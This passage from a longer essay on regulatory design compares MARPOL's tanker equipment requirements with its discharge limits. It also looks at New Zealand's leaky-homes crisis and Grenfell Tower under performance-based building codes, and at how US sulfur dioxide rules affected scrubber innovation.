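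Mitchell's discharge data came from oil company surveys from 1972 to 1977. The oil companies' own tankers cut their discharges sharply over that period but still averaged about three times the upcoming legal limit, while independent tankers averaged about thirty times the limit. For a 100,000-ton cargo, the limit would allow 6.7 tons of discharge, compared with about 20 tons from an oil company tanker and 200 tons from an independent one.

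The evidence on discharges is weaker than the evidence on equipment, because the surveys stopped just before the limit took legal effect. For later years, Mitchell cites oil slicks, dead seabirds, admissions by shipping representatives and two studies by the National Academy of Sciences. The first study, in 1981, assumed that 50% of the fleet was violating the total limit, and the second, in 1989, assumed 15–20%. Both figures are experts' assumptions rather than counts of violations. If they are about right, the gap in compliance between the two rules was very large in 1981 and much smaller by 1989. Some of that improvement may have come from the equipment itself, since a tanker with separate ballast tanks has much less oily water to discharge.

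The treaty was only part of the reason so many tankers had the equipment. Crude oil washing saved an owner about $9,000 a voyage, partly because cleaner tanks hold more cargo and need fewer repairs, and many oil companies adopted it before they had to. Among tankers built before 1980, whose owners could choose either system, 89% had crude oil washing and only 36% had segregated tanks. Among those built from 1980 to 1982, 95% had crude oil washing, although MARPOL did not yet require it.

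Segregated ballast tanks (SBT) are better evidence, because they brought the owner no income. An analyst at the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, told Mitchell, "If there were not a regulatory requirement, there would not be SBT."

### Four explanations

Mitchell attributes the success of the equipment rules to their transparency, credible sanctions, use of existing inspection bodies and prevention of violations.

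Violations of the equipment rules were easier to detect because a missing tank is hard to hide. The shipyard knows about it before the ship is built, and so does the classification society, a private company that inspects ships and certifies them for insurers. Inspectors in any port can check for the tank later, without having to catch the ship discharging oil. An owner who paid for segregated tanks could therefore be fairly sure that competitors were paying too, whereas a captain who kept oil on board had good reason to think that others were dumping theirs.

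Sanctions for illegal discharges were weak. From 1983 to 1990, states convicted and fined fewer than a third of the violators they detected. Fewer than 15% of the cases they referred to flag states led to a fine, since a flag state that prosecuted vigorously might lose shipowners, and their registration fees, to another flag. The average fine since 1975 had never exceeded $7,000, so a detected violator could expect to pay only about $2,300 on average. Counting undetected discharges lowers the expected fine per discharge further.

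A port could detain a ship for an equipment violation without a conviction or any action by the flag state. Detention cost the owner several thousand dollars a day, and a forced refit could cost millions. A few major importing countries could make the threat of detention serious by themselves, because owners wanted to trade there. A ship without the right certificate could also lose its insurance.

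Existing bodies did most of the checking, which kept costs low for governments. Classification societies added pollution equipment to the many items they already checked, and port authorities added it to their safety and customs inspections. In 1982 the maritime authorities of fourteen European states agreed to inspect 25% of the ships entering their ports each year. Mitchell reports that all fourteen checked pollution certificates, and that the share reported to the International Maritime Organization as missing or inaccurate fell from 9% to 1% between 1984 and 1990.

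Jack Devanney, who spent decades buying, building and running very large tankers, remembers these inspections differently. In *The Tankship Tromedy* (Devanney, 2006), he writes that almost everyone ignored the European agreement for ten years. The few inspections concentrated on the crew's living conditions. His own ships called at European ports several hundred times in this period, and he didn't know the agreement existed.

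Inspectors may have visited thousands of ships a year but few large tankers. In any case, the timing suggests that port inspections were not the main cause of compliance. Shipyards were already building tankers with segregated ballast by 1981, before the European agreement. MARPOL's oil rules entered into force only on 2 October 1983 (Slov-Lex, 2025), and Mitchell found that no state detained a tanker for lacking the equipment before then.

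The remaining cause is prevention. A tanker that makes ten voyages a year for thirty years gives its captains 300 chances to break the total discharge limit, and each captain can decide alone. The owner has one chance to order a ship without segregated tanks, and must then persuade a shipyard, a classification society and an insurer to agree. Mitchell points out that if owners had complied mainly out of fear of punishment, some would have tested the rules first to see who enforced them. He found no such period of early violations. He cannot properly separate the four causes, though, because the equipment rules had all of them and the discharge limits had almost none.

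### Required equipment that crews bypass

Oily water separators, which the same treaty requires, are a counterexample to the idea that regulators should require equipment whenever they can't observe a result. Water, fuel and lubricating oil from a ship's engine room collect in the bilge, the lowest part of the hull. A separator filters this mixture before the crew pumps it overboard. Maritime New Zealand's *Marine Protection Rules Part 122* (2025), which put the treaty's requirements into national law, generally require filtering equipment on ships of 400 gross tonnage or more. The filtered water may contain at most 15 parts of oil per million. Ships of 10,000 gross tonnage or more also need an alarm and a device that automatically stops the discharge if the water is too oily.

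None of this helps if the crew bypasses the separator. For *Cargo ships dumping oil into the sea go unpunished* (2022), Bernhard, Bayer, Werkhäuser and their reporting partners interviewed five seafarers who had witnessed illegal dumping. Almost all described the same method. The crew connects a small portable pump in about five minutes and moves the bilge water into another tank, usually the sewage tank. Ships may empty untreated sewage on the high seas, so the oil goes out with it, often at night or in bad weather. The crew can then take the pump apart and hide it, and an inspector in the next port will find an approved separator in working order.

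The reason is mostly money and time. Proper treatment and disposal can cost a ship more than $200,000 a year, depending on its type and age. MARPOL, as reprinted by the US Marine Mammal Commission, allows a discharge only if the ship "has in operation" the required filtering equipment. An inspector in port can confirm that a ship has the equipment, but the crew operates it at sea, where discharges were already hard to police.

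Researchers who examined satellite images taken between 2014 and 2019 found 90,411 slicks from ships, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Only 0.5% of 90,000 Oil Slicks Reported* (2025). Over the same period, the shipping publication Lloyd's List had records of only 474 pollution incidents reported to the authorities, or about one for every 190 slicks. The researchers also concluded that a slick visible by satellite exceeds the legal limit at least a thousandfold, so a crew that used its separator properly would not have left one.

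The comparison suggests that the chance of detection was well below 1% per visible slick in most of the world's oceans, and that the chance of punishment was even lower. It doesn't show what share of ships cheat, since one ship can leave many slicks. The figures also cover every kind of vessel, not only tankers, and nobody matched the 474 reports to particular slicks.

A satellite image of a slick also doesn't prove which ship made it. The European Union has run a satellite alert system since 2007, and Bernhard and colleagues report that illegal dumping in EU waters has fallen since then. Yet EU auditors found that member states check fewer than half of the possible spills and confirm pollution in only 7% of cases. Oil begins to disperse within hours, but in 2019 authorities verified only 1.5% of spills within the critical first three hours. Using images analysed by the environmental group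 SkyTruth, the reporters identified more than 1,500 potential dumps worldwide over eighteen months, but could name a likely ship for only about 180. Some of those slicks may have been vegetable or fish oil, which can't be told apart from mineral oil in the images.

Fines differ widely between countries. In Germany they can be as low as $16,600, so a ship that saves $200,000 a year by dumping would still come out ahead even if it paid that fine every month. *Oily Water Pollution Prosecutions Continue*, by the law firm Blank Rome, describes a 2022 US case in which a ship manager agreed to a fine of $1.1 million. A fine of that size would deter a ship with the same saving if its chance of paying were about 18% a year. The conviction was for keeping false records of the discharges. A ship carries its records into port, so prosecutors didn't need to catch the crew dumping at sea.

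### Built-in and operated measures

An inspector who finds a segregated tank and a separator on board can count on the tank at sea but not on the separator, because the tank is built in and the separator works only if someone runs it. Whether equipment that must be operated gets used depends largely on who gains from running it.

| Measure | What the crew must do each time | Who gains financially |
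|---|---|---|
| Segregated ballast tanks | Fill and empty them as usual | No one |
| Crude oil washing | Wash the tanks while unloading | Cargo owner and shipowner |
| Load on top | Separate the oil and keep it | Cargo owner |
| Oily water separator | Run and maintain the filter, and dispose of the residue | No one |

Crude oil washing needs a crew to run it, but the owner loses money when the crew doesn't. The register Mitchell used records only that the machines were on board, but the savings make it likely that crews used them. Load on top pays only if the shipowner also owns the cargo, which matches the difference between oil company tankers and independent ones. The separator costs money every time it runs, and no one on the ship gets any of it back.

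Automatic monitoring does not guarantee that tankers obey discharge limits. Existing tankers without segregated ballast had to use a monitor that records how much oil is in the discharged water and stops the discharge if it exceeds the limit. Devanney writes that these monitors are hard to tamper with but easy to bypass, if an owner is willing to risk an inspector noticing a gap in the records or a crew member reporting the bypass. Much software, including the safeguards in AI systems, can likewise be switched off after an inspection.

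Built-in measures need some maintenance too. Devanney calls protecting seawater ballast tanks from corrosion one of the hardest jobs a tanker crew has. A very large tanker from before MARPOL had about 25,000 square metres of painted surface in these tanks, and its successor had about 80,000. Neglecting this work can weaken the ship over the years, though it does not immediately put oil back into the ballast.

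### American pressure and a small number of shipyards

Some scholars credit the United States with MARPOL's success. The US government had threatened to impose its own equipment rules on every tanker entering its ports, and in 1978 Congress passed a law that covered segregated ballast and crude oil washing. The US Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 1-81* (1981) gave guidance on enforcing the law two years before the treaty's oil rules entered into force. Mitchell's *Intentional Oil Pollution* (1993) agrees that the stronger rules came from a more powerful leading state that had watched earlier policies fail for more than fifteen years.

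He argues, however, that American power explains why governments adopted the rules but not why owners around the world obeyed them. The United States had less than 20% of world oil imports and less than 7% of tanker registrations. If the US alone had required segregated tanks, owners could have fitted them to just enough ships to serve American ports. Japan, which opposed the requirement, had a larger share of shipbuilding, registrations and imports.

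This reply is good but not conclusive, because a country with a fifth of imports could influence more than a fifth of tankers. An owner who orders a ship to last thirty years may pay extra for the freedom to trade anywhere, and to sell the ship to someone who wants that freedom. But American pressure worked through equipment, which an inspector could check in an American port. The United States would have had far more trouble using the same power to control what a foreign captain discharged in the middle of the Atlantic.

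The small number of companies that build, classify and insure tankers also helped. Mitchell includes this in his explanation, but it limits how far his result applies. In *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2006), he warns that an agreement may perform well because its problem was easy, and that the nature of a problem also influences which rules governments choose. He compares the few factories that made ozone-depleting chemicals with the millions of people who could trade in endangered species. A rule that depends on a few gatekeepers would do little to control the trade in endangered species.

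Owners can also find other gatekeepers. The tankers in Russia's "shadow fleet" have anonymous owners and often use little-known insurers and poorly regarded or even non-existent registries. The Maritime Executive's *Russia's Shadow Fleet is Pumping Oily Waste Overboard* (2025) reports that satellite images showed at least five of these tankers leaving slicks on the way to European waters. It doesn't suggest that the tankers lack segregated tanks. They are older than average and presumably came from ordinary shipyards. A tank welded into the hull stays there when the ship changes hands, but the new owner decides whether to use the separator properly.

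### Did the rules make the sea cleaner?

High compliance matters only if the equipment reduces pollution. Mitchell argues that the required equipment, once fitted, reduces intentional discharges at least as much as the discharge limits would, and that most experts agreed these discharges had fallen since MARPOL took effect. Devanney, who is critical of most tanker regulation, agrees that segregated ballast eliminates the great bulk of oily ballast water. It is less certain how far discharges fell and how much of the fall the rules caused. Rising oil prices in the 1970s also gave cargo owners a reason to waste less oil, and the company surveys that could have tracked the change had ended. Mitchell also concedes that the equipment may have cost more than the cleaner sea was worth.

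Devanney's more serious criticism is that segregated tanks made accidents worse. A tanker that can no longer use the same space for oil and ballast needs more volume, so designers made the tanks 10–20% taller, which increases the pressure that pushes oil out when a ship runs aground. They also used fewer, larger cargo tanks (about 11 instead of 24 on a very large tanker), so a single hole could release more oil. Devanney estimates that a tanker built to the 1978 rules spills about twice as much as a good older one in the International Maritime Organization's standard accident scenario. He thinks the *Exxon Valdez*, which ran aground in Alaska in 1989, spilled about 10 million litres more than an older design would have.

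The volume of oil spilled in accidents still fell by about two-thirds around 1980, according to Devanney's database. He credits the oil companies, which became more careful about whose ships they hired after the *Amoco Cadiz* spilled 267 million litres on the French coast in 1978. A slump in the tanker market also let them choose the best ships for almost the same price as the worst. He gives MARPOL no credit, because its rules were not yet in force and mostly dealt with ballast. He also distrusts the classification societies on which Mitchell's explanation depends, because they compete for fees from the shipyards and owners they inspect. He writes that they let the required strength of hulls decline by about 10% between the early 1970s and early 1980s.

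These criticisms can be true without undermining Mitchell's finding. A surveyor under commercial pressure may overlook thin steel or a crack, which are matters of degree, but would find it much harder to certify ballast tanks that the ship doesn't have. The additional accidental spills also seem unlikely to cancel out the benefit, at least by weight. Tankers spilled an average of roughly 110,000 tons (about 130 million litres) a year in accidents during the 1980s. Doubling that would add far less oil than the million tons a year that tankers used to discharge on purpose. Weight is a crude measure of harm, though, since an accident can put tens of thousands of tons on one stretch of coast, and the *Exxon Valdez* spill alone killed hundreds of thousands of birds.

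## What happened when building codes switched from methods to results?

New Zealand and England both replaced detailed building rules with short statements of the result a building must achieve. In New Zealand, tens of thousands of new homes leaked and many rotted. In England, 72 people died in 2017 when fire spread up the new cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London. Many people blamed the switch, but both countries had also made it hard to tell whether a wall met the requirement.

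### How a performance-based code works

A performance-based code starts from a broad aim and narrows it to something a builder can try to prove. New Zealand's clause on rain, for example, has these levels:

| Level | What the code contains |
|---|---|
| Objective | Protect people from illness or injury caused by outside moisture |
| Functional requirement | The building must adequately resist moisture from outside |
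| Performance criterion | Roofs and walls must keep out water "that could cause undue dampness, or damage to building elements" |
| Proof | Follow an acceptable solution, or persuade the authority that an alternative complies |

An acceptable solution is a published method that the law treats as meeting the performance standard. In New Zealand these were the old prescriptive standards (Mumford 2011, *Best Practice Regulation*), so a cautious builder could carry on much as before. An alternative solution was a one-off design. The local council had to decide whether there were "reasonable grounds" to think the design met the code, and could take expert advice or ask the national regulator, the Building Industry Authority, for a ruling.

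The code is a performance standard that contains an optional design standard. A builder who follows the published method needs only an inspector who can compare the wall with the drawings. If the builder uses a different method, someone has to predict how the wall will perform over many years of rain.

### New Zealand's new walls

The Building Act 1991 introduced the new system, and the code came into force on 1 January 1993. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the main purpose was to make building cheaper and more inventive, and that the change had been in preparation since the late 1970s, when the industry began to complain about heavy-handed rules.

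The Act also ended the councils' monopoly on checking buildings. Owners could now hire a private certifier, and the council had to accept the certifier's certificate that a building complied. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, points out that the Act was unusual in not requiring anyone to inspect a building during construction.

From the mid-1990s, buyers in the big cities wanted Mediterranean-style houses with flat plaster walls, balconies and no eaves. Builders covered the timber frames with monolithic cladding, a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene. From 1995 the timber was often untreated. Many walls also had no cavity behind the cladding to drain water.

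Each of these changes removed a defence against rain. Eaves had kept much of the water off the wall, a cavity would have let any water that got in drain out, and treated timber would have lasted longer when wet. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) stress in *Weathertight buildings* that people made these choices at different times and for different reasons, and nobody foresaw the combination. The Mediterranean also gets less rain than Auckland, and the wind blows less of it sideways.

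In February 2002 the Building Industry Authority appointed three people to investigate. Their report, Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002), *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, is the best account of what went wrong on site. They saw houses in which large parts of the frame had rotted within two years of construction. Some builders had left out flashings, the strips that direct water away from joints, even around windows and doors.

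### How the walls got approved

The code's wording on rain sets no numerical limit for "undue" dampness. The official method for verifying compliance in houses had nine lines on windows, doors and cladding, most of which referred to a laboratory test for weathertightness in a joint Australian and New Zealand standard. Hunn and colleagues found no mention of that test in the cladding appraisals they reviewed, and they knew of no specific testing of how well the claddings kept out weather.

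The Act had provided a stricter route. A manufacturer could ask the Building Industry Authority to accredit a product. Councils then had to accept the product and were protected from lawsuits over it. By 2002 the Authority had accredited 11 products, none of them claddings. Several cladding manufacturers had applied but gave up after the Authority found their evidence inadequate. Manufacturers complained that accreditation was slow and costly and brought them no commercial benefit.

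They didn't need it, because councils accepted an easier alternative, an appraisal from BRANZ, the country's building research association. BRANZ had issued about 26 appraisals of cladding systems. In its recent certificates, it stated that a product would meet, "or contribute to meeting", the code if people designed, installed and maintained it properly. Hunn and colleagues thought a council could learn very little from this. Many leaks began at joints between products that different trades had installed, so a wall could leak even if an appraisal of the panel alone was correct. Councils accepted the appraisals anyway, because they lacked the staff to investigate further and their lawyers advised that an appraisal was enough.

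Inspections could have caught missing flashings, but only before the cladding covered them. The investigators found little evidence of inspections at that stage. Several people told them that customers wouldn't pay the fees. Some councils also judged their staff by how many consents they issued and how quickly, which gave inspectors a reason to inspect less thoroughly.

May describes the result as a race to the bottom. Developers could build in a lenient council area, and could choose either the council or a private certifier. Local politicians often wanted the development too. This account is plausible, but Hunn and colleagues saw little difference in performance between the councils and the certifiers. Competition may have lowered the councils' standards to the certifiers' level, or neither may have been able to judge the new walls, regardless of who paid them.

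Builders behaved partly as the economic theory predicts. Companies that built a hundred or more houses a year from proven designs generally didn't have the leaks. Designers complained that councils were reluctant to approve alternatives, so people used the published methods more than they should have. But the investigators thought approval had become too easy for cladding. Monolithic cladding was used on about 41% of new homes.

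### How many homes, and at what cost?

The estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. NZ Herald reports how the official figures grew after 2002. The later, higher figures come from a 2009 study by the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers, an expert panel's views, as summarised in the trade magazine Building Today, and Easton's *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* (2010). The last column divides the cost by the number of homes.

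| Estimate | Homes | Total cost (NZ$) | Cost per home (NZ$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunn and colleagues, 2002 | 6,000 to 12,000 | 120 to 240 million | 20,000 |
| Later cabinet paper | 15,000 | About 1 billion | 67,000 |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers, 2009 | 42,000 | 11.3 billion | 269,000 |
| Expert panel | 89,000 | Almost 23 billion | 258,000 |
| Highest figure in Easton | 110,000 | 33 billion | 300,000 |

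The 2002 figure was a rough guess that covered only apartments. It assumed half of those with monolithic cladding needed repairs, at $20,000 each. PricewaterhouseCoopers covered all dwellings built between 1992 and 2008 and included legal and other costs. By then it was also clear that patching a wall often wasn't enough. The expert panel put the average cost of recladding a house at $300,000.

The panel and PricewaterhouseCoopers nearly agree on the cost per home but disagree about how many homes would fail. The panel expected 80% to 100% of homes with monolithic cladding to fail within 15 years, which officials thought was an overstatement. Settling the question would have required cutting into the walls of houses that looked sound, and owners had little reason to allow that because a known leak lowers the price of a house. Many lawsuits also ended in confidential settlements. Easton called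 $11.3 billion the lowest current estimate in 2010, although PricewaterhouseCoopers' range started at 22,000 homes, about half the number used to calculate that figure.

Some homes would have leaked under the old rules, so none of these figures measures what the new law cost the country. Layton makes a rough estimate of that cost. He converts the $11.3 billion to 1991 prices, discounts future repairs at 8% a year, removes taxes and the leaks he thinks would have happened anyway, and adds an allowance for other buildings. The result is $1.43 billion. New Zealand put up $77 billion of buildings between 1993 and 2005, so he concludes that the reform would have paid for itself if it made building about 1.8% more productive.

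But Layton discounts the repairs and not the buildings. If we discount both the same way and spread the construction evenly over the period, the reform needed a gain of about 3.5%, which is still not huge. Layton doesn't show that any such gain occurred, though, and he leaves out illness and distress because he can't put a number on them.

### Was the performance code to blame?

May thinks the cause was missing accountability. New Zealand had given builders freedom without paying for anyone to check their work. He thinks leaks would have appeared under the old rules too, since they also appeared in Canada and the United States, but officials would very likely have noticed and dealt with them before they became a crisis.

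The Canadian case only half supports this, because the more prescriptive system there caught the problem sooner than New Zealand's but still not very early. Vancouver suspended most use of one type of cladding in January 1996, years before New Zealand reacted. By then, according to figures that Hunn and colleagues repeat, more than half of the 800 low-rise condominium complexes built there between 1980 and 1995 leaked. An estimated 50,000 units needed repairs at C$35,000 to C$40,000 each, or up to C$2 billion altogether, and the builders' warranty scheme collapsed.

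New Zealand's official inquiries kept the performance approach. Hunn and colleagues wrote that it had allowed risky buildings to multiply quickly, but that there was "not sufficient evidence" to blame it. They reported that almost everyone in the industry supported it. That support is weak evidence in its favour, since the industry had gained the most freedom from the approach and the regulator that ran the system had commissioned the report. A parliamentary inquiry, which May quotes, blamed a systemic failure in which many participants had not complied with a framework that was partly sound.

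The inquiries were more critical of how the government ran the system. Extracts published by the journalist Andrew Laxon describe a regulator with too little authority, which "needs teeth and needs to show them occasionally". Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report* shows that the regulator didn't tell its minister about the leaks until 30 April 2002, ten weeks after appointing the investigators. Its chairman apologised but said that any earlier report would have been anecdotal.

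Zuccollo and Hensen also dispute that the type of code caused the failure. They argue that prescriptive codes fail too when the assumptions behind them are wrong, as in the Christchurch earthquakes, where houses that complied with prescriptive rules stood on ground that nobody had properly understood. They see the biggest gap in the 1991 law as its lack of a plan for large losses that fall on a few people. Builders and designers traded as limited companies, and many had dissolved by the time the walls rotted. The law let an owner recover the whole loss from any party at fault, so the councils, which can raise taxes, paid most of the bill. Central government then helped them.

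The Building Performance Guarantee Corporation, which protected buyers of new homes, might have limited the damage had the government not closed it in 1987. A state commission proposed something similar in 1990 to go with the new code, but ministers left it out. Easton suggests that an insurer with its own money at risk might have spotted the leaks sooner.

These explanations all fit the facts and are compatible, but a comparison within the New Zealand code gives better evidence about the type of rule. The same inspectors checked the same houses for structural strength, where the published methods were highly prescriptive and alternatives had to meet detailed criteria. People told Hunn and colleagues that the rules on moisture and durability were so vague that officials avoided them and concentrated on structure instead. The report describes no comparable crisis of houses collapsing because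 of bad structural design.

This suggests that the problem was a performance standard without a working measure. New Zealand's structural standard had a written requirement, a numerical criterion and a test. Its standard for keeping out rain had only a written requirement and a test that hardly anyone seems to have used on houses. In practice, the rain standard was close to a general duty not to build leaky walls, and the penalty came ten years later, when there was often nobody left to pay it.

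### The replacement law of 2004

Parliament passed a new Building Act in 2004. Councils that check buildings must now be accredited, after an outside body assesses their staff, equipment and procedures. Private organisations can still apply, but must show that they can protect consumers. By 2011, when Layton wrote, 69 councils were accredited and no private organisation was, so competition between certifiers had ended in practice, although the law still allowed it.

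Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010) calls the new system "still performance-based but more conservative". The rewritten acceptable solution for external moisture gives a house points for risks such as high wind, narrow eaves, complicated walls and exposed decks. A house with a higher score needs a drained cavity behind most claddings, and one with too high a score can't use the published method. A builder can still propose something else, but the default is now much more detailed. Hunn and colleagues had recommended more prescriptive solutions of this kind, while insisting that nobody wanted to go back to the old rules.

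Cavities probably helped in part, since they let out water that would otherwise have stayed in the wall. But leaks continue. BRANZ (2020) refers to several studies that found weathertightness problems in houses less than ten years old. When BRANZ researchers asked people in the industry why, their answers pointed to a failure of the system as a whole (*Industry perceptions of weathertightness failure in residential construction*, 2020). Neither summary gives a rate that we could compare with the 1990s, so leaks may have become much rarer or less destructive.

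Responsibility also stayed unclear. A government review in 2009 found that many designers thought the builder was responsible for meeting the code, while builders thought the council was. The review also concluded that the system was more costly than necessary. In August 2025 the government announced that it would make each party liable only for its own share of a defect. Councils would then no longer have to pay a bankrupt builder's share, but the owner would have to pay it unless the builder was insured.

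### Grenfell Tower and the cladding test

England switched earlier, when the Building Act 1984 and the regulations of 1985 replaced detailed rules with brief functional requirements. The Act also let private "approved inspectors" compete with councils. The law required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking into account the building's height, use and position.

Unlike New Zealand's rule on rain, this one came with a serious test. Official guidance, Approved Document B, offered two main ways to show that the cladding on a tall building complied. A developer could use components that each met certain fire classifications, or commission a large-scale test, BS 8414, of the whole cladding system. In this test, a laboratory builds a section of wall about eight metres high, burns a large stack of timber at the bottom and measures how hot the wall becomes higher up. The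 wall fails if the temperature five metres above the fire rises by more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds within the first 15 minutes.

The test could distinguish dangerous walls from safer ones. After the Grenfell Tower fire, the government commissioned seven such tests on combinations of panels and insulation. Both walls with the type of panel used on the tower, thin aluminium sheets around a polyethylene core, failed, even with non-combustible mineral wool insulation behind the panels.

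But nobody had run this test on the Grenfell wall before the fire. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) describes failures in the test and the guidance, and much of it concerns companies that misled their customers. Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, failed a large-scale test with its product in early 2014. For a second test that May, it put fire-resistant boards at critical points in the wall, and the wall passed. The Building Research Establishment, the laboratory that ran the test, didn't mention the boards in its report. Celotex then sold the insulation as suitable for tall buildings.

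Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, had a genuine pass from a 2005 fire test. The company used it to sell the product for tall buildings in general, although the result applied only to the wall tested. It later changed the product's composition, and a newer version did badly in a 2007 test. The Inquiry concluded that Kingspan had knowingly created a false market. Arconic, which made the panels, concealed test results showing that they burned much worse when folded into the shape later used on the tower.

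The component route had a different weakness, which was that it let designers rely on "Class 0", a British rating based on small tests of how a product's surface burns. Aluminium does well in these tests, which reveal little about the plastic behind it. The guidance also said that insulation and "filler material" in tall buildings should have limited combustibility. After the fire, the government claimed that this covered the cores of panels, but many designers had not read it that way. Designers also commonly treated the guidance as law, although a wall could comply with it and still not resist fire adequately.

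An inspector should have caught some of this. The Inquiry found that Kensington and Chelsea council's building control department failed to do its job properly. No private firm had checked the tower, so competition can't be the direct cause. But the Inquiry was concerned about the conflict of interest when inspectors depend on developers for business, and it criticised the largest private inspection body, the National House Building Council, for failing to keep its regulatory work free of commercial pressure.

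### An outcome-based system and a ban

The government asked Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired the national workplace safety regulator, to review the rules. Her final report, *Building a Safer Future* (May 2018), described an industry in a race to the bottom, with ambiguous guidance and weak enforcement. She argued that detailed rules are a poor way to make complex buildings safe, because people follow them and stop thinking about the risk. She said that those who build and own tall blocks of flats should instead have to show a regulator they had not chosen that the building is safe.

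On the day Hackitt's report came out, the government announced that it would consult on a ban on combustible cladding, which she had not recommended. The ban took effect in December 2018 and covers the external walls of new blocks of flats, hospitals, care homes and student housing more than 18 metres high. With some exceptions, materials in these walls must belong to one of the top two European fire classes. In December 2022 the government added hotels and banned the type of panel used on Grenfell Tower from new buildings of any height.

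Hackitt's preference and the ban on combustible materials deal with different failures. The ban is a design standard, and an inspector can check compliance from delivery notes and a sample of the panel. It also closes the large-scale test route for the buildings it covers, so a manufacturer gains nothing there by doctoring a test wall. The ban still depends on measured results, since a laboratory has to assign each product a fire class. It also does nothing about missing fire doors or blocked stairs, for which a duty to look at the whole building is more useful.

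In England, the Building Safety Act 2022 created a Building Safety Regulator. Since October 2023, developers have needed its approval before they start building any residential building of at least 18 metres or seven storeys, and they can no longer choose who checks their work. The regulator is supposed to decide on new buildings within 12 weeks, but in 2025 decisions often took several times as long, partly because it lacked qualified staff and partly because many applications were poor. In January 2026 the government moved it out of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, and into a separate body.

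For lower buildings, developers can still choose between a council and a private firm for building control. The Inquiry recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should perform building control, and the government set one up in 2025. The government also removed the British surface ratings, including Class 0, from the fire guidance in March 2025.

### What an inspector needs before a performance code can work

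Zuccollo, Hensen and Yeabsley argue in *Weathertight Buildings and Performance-based Regulation* that a performance rule needs a defined outcome, a set level, an accurate way to measure the result and a plan for catastrophic failure. New Zealand's rule on rain defined an outcome but met little of the rest. England's large-scale test shows that a good measure is not enough either. The result has to apply to the wall that someone actually builds, including its joints and windows, and the code must not let builders comply more easily by measuring something else.

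Whoever judges the evidence has to understand it. Mumford distinguishes competent officials from experts, who can make sound judgements when the evidence is incomplete, and suggests that becoming an expert takes at least ten years of demanding practice. Most New Zealand inspectors were former builders who knew a great deal about traditional houses but much less about the chemistry of sealants. Inspectors need less of this knowledge under a prescriptive code because the code is already based on years of trial and error.

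Independent assessors are harder to find than competent ones, because the people who know most about a new product usually work for its manufacturer or sell services to it. In England the manufacturer commissioned the fire test, built the test wall and decided which results to show customers. Stopping building developers from choosing their own inspectors does not change this. A regulator would also have to see the failed tests. Rules that let AI developers choose their own assessors would raise the same problem.

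New Zealand's code requires a building's structure to last 50 years, and even a competent and independent assessor can't check a prediction that far ahead. Mumford proposes treating new methods as experiments. For example, a regulator could allow a thousand houses of a new design and watch them before allowing more. Zuccollo and Hensen like the principle but doubt it would work for housing, because houses take too long to fail and builders would have moved on to other methods before the results came in.

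Sometimes people discover the failure in time to prevent harm. In 2001, sixteen years before the Grenfell fire, the British government paid for large-scale cladding tests. In one test, aluminium panels with a polyethylene core burned violently, according to the Inquiry. The government kept the results confidential and did not tighten the rules.

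## Do performance standards lead to more innovation?

Performance standards encourage innovation because any method that achieves the required result can find customers. When a law instead requires a specific device, nobody can earn much from inventing a different one, because firms may not use it as a substitute. Montgomery and colleagues list this incentive to innovate among the main benefits of performance standards and write that design standards often discourage or even outlaw innovation in compliance.

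Some inventions make compliance cheaper and others reduce harm, but the argument treats them all alike. Suppose a power station would emit 50,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year without controls, and its scrubber removes 90% of that. Three inventors each offer the owner a replacement. The first is a scrubber that also removes 90% but costs $1 million a year less to run. The second is a completely different kind of device that removes 90% and saves $2 million a year. The third is a scrubber that costs the same as the present one but removes 97%. The table shows what each invention is worth to the owner per year.

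| Rule | Cheaper scrubber | Cheaper new device | Cleaner scrubber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design standard: install a scrubber that removes 90% | $1 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Performance standard: remove 90% | $1 million | $2 million | Nothing |
| Tradable permits: hold one for every ton emitted, at $100 each | $1 million | $2 million | $350,000 |

The performance standard does better than the design standard only for the new device. Neither standard gives the owner a reason to buy the cleaner scrubber, because the owner gains nothing by removing more than the law requires. Permits do give the owner a reason, because an owner who buys the cleaner scrubber needs 3,500 fewer of them.

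### The rules for American power stations

US power stations faced rules close to all three of these within 25 years. In 1970 a utility could reduce its sulfur dioxide emissions by burning low-sulfur coal, by removing some of the sulfur from the coal before burning it (commercial methods removed less than 30%) or by installing a scrubber. A London power station had a scrubber in 1926, but American utilities had hardly used the technology by 1970.

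| Rule | Requirement | Ways to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1971, new plants | Emit at most 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat from the fuel | Low-sulfur coal, cleaned coal or a scrubber |
| 1979, new plants | Also remove 90% of the sulfur dioxide, or 70% if emissions are very low | A scrubber |
| 1990 law, dirtiest old plants from 1995 and most plants from 2000 | Hold a permit for every ton emitted | Any method, or buying permits |

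The 1979 rule set a removal percentage that only a scrubber could meet, so in practice it was a design standard. Congress had wanted this when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1977. According to *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001), the aim was to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulfur coal. A utility that has to buy a scrubber anyway has less reason to buy cleaner coal from elsewhere.

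The 1990 law repealed the 90% requirement and let utilities trade permits. With that freedom, utilities made about 55% of their 1995 emission reductions by switching to low-sulfur coal and other fuels, and 45% by using scrubbers.

### Did inventors make scrubbers cheaper or cleaner?

Popp compared how inventions from before and after 1990 affected scrubbers. The data cover 180 scrubbers that American coal plants brought into service between 1973 and 1997, and US patents on sulfur dioxide control going back to 1900. Patented ideas take time to put into use and eventually go out of date, so Popp gave each patent a weight that rises until four years after the grant and then falls. Each year's weighted total represents the knowledge available to someone building a scrubber that year.

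Popp then estimated how this total affected the share of sulfur dioxide that new scrubbers removed, after allowing for the price of low-sulfur coal and the rules each plant faced. A patent from before the permit era raised the removal rate by 0.0003 percentage points, which is practically nothing, while one from 1992 or later raised it by 0.024 points. At 66 patents a year, each year's inventions added about 1.6 points.

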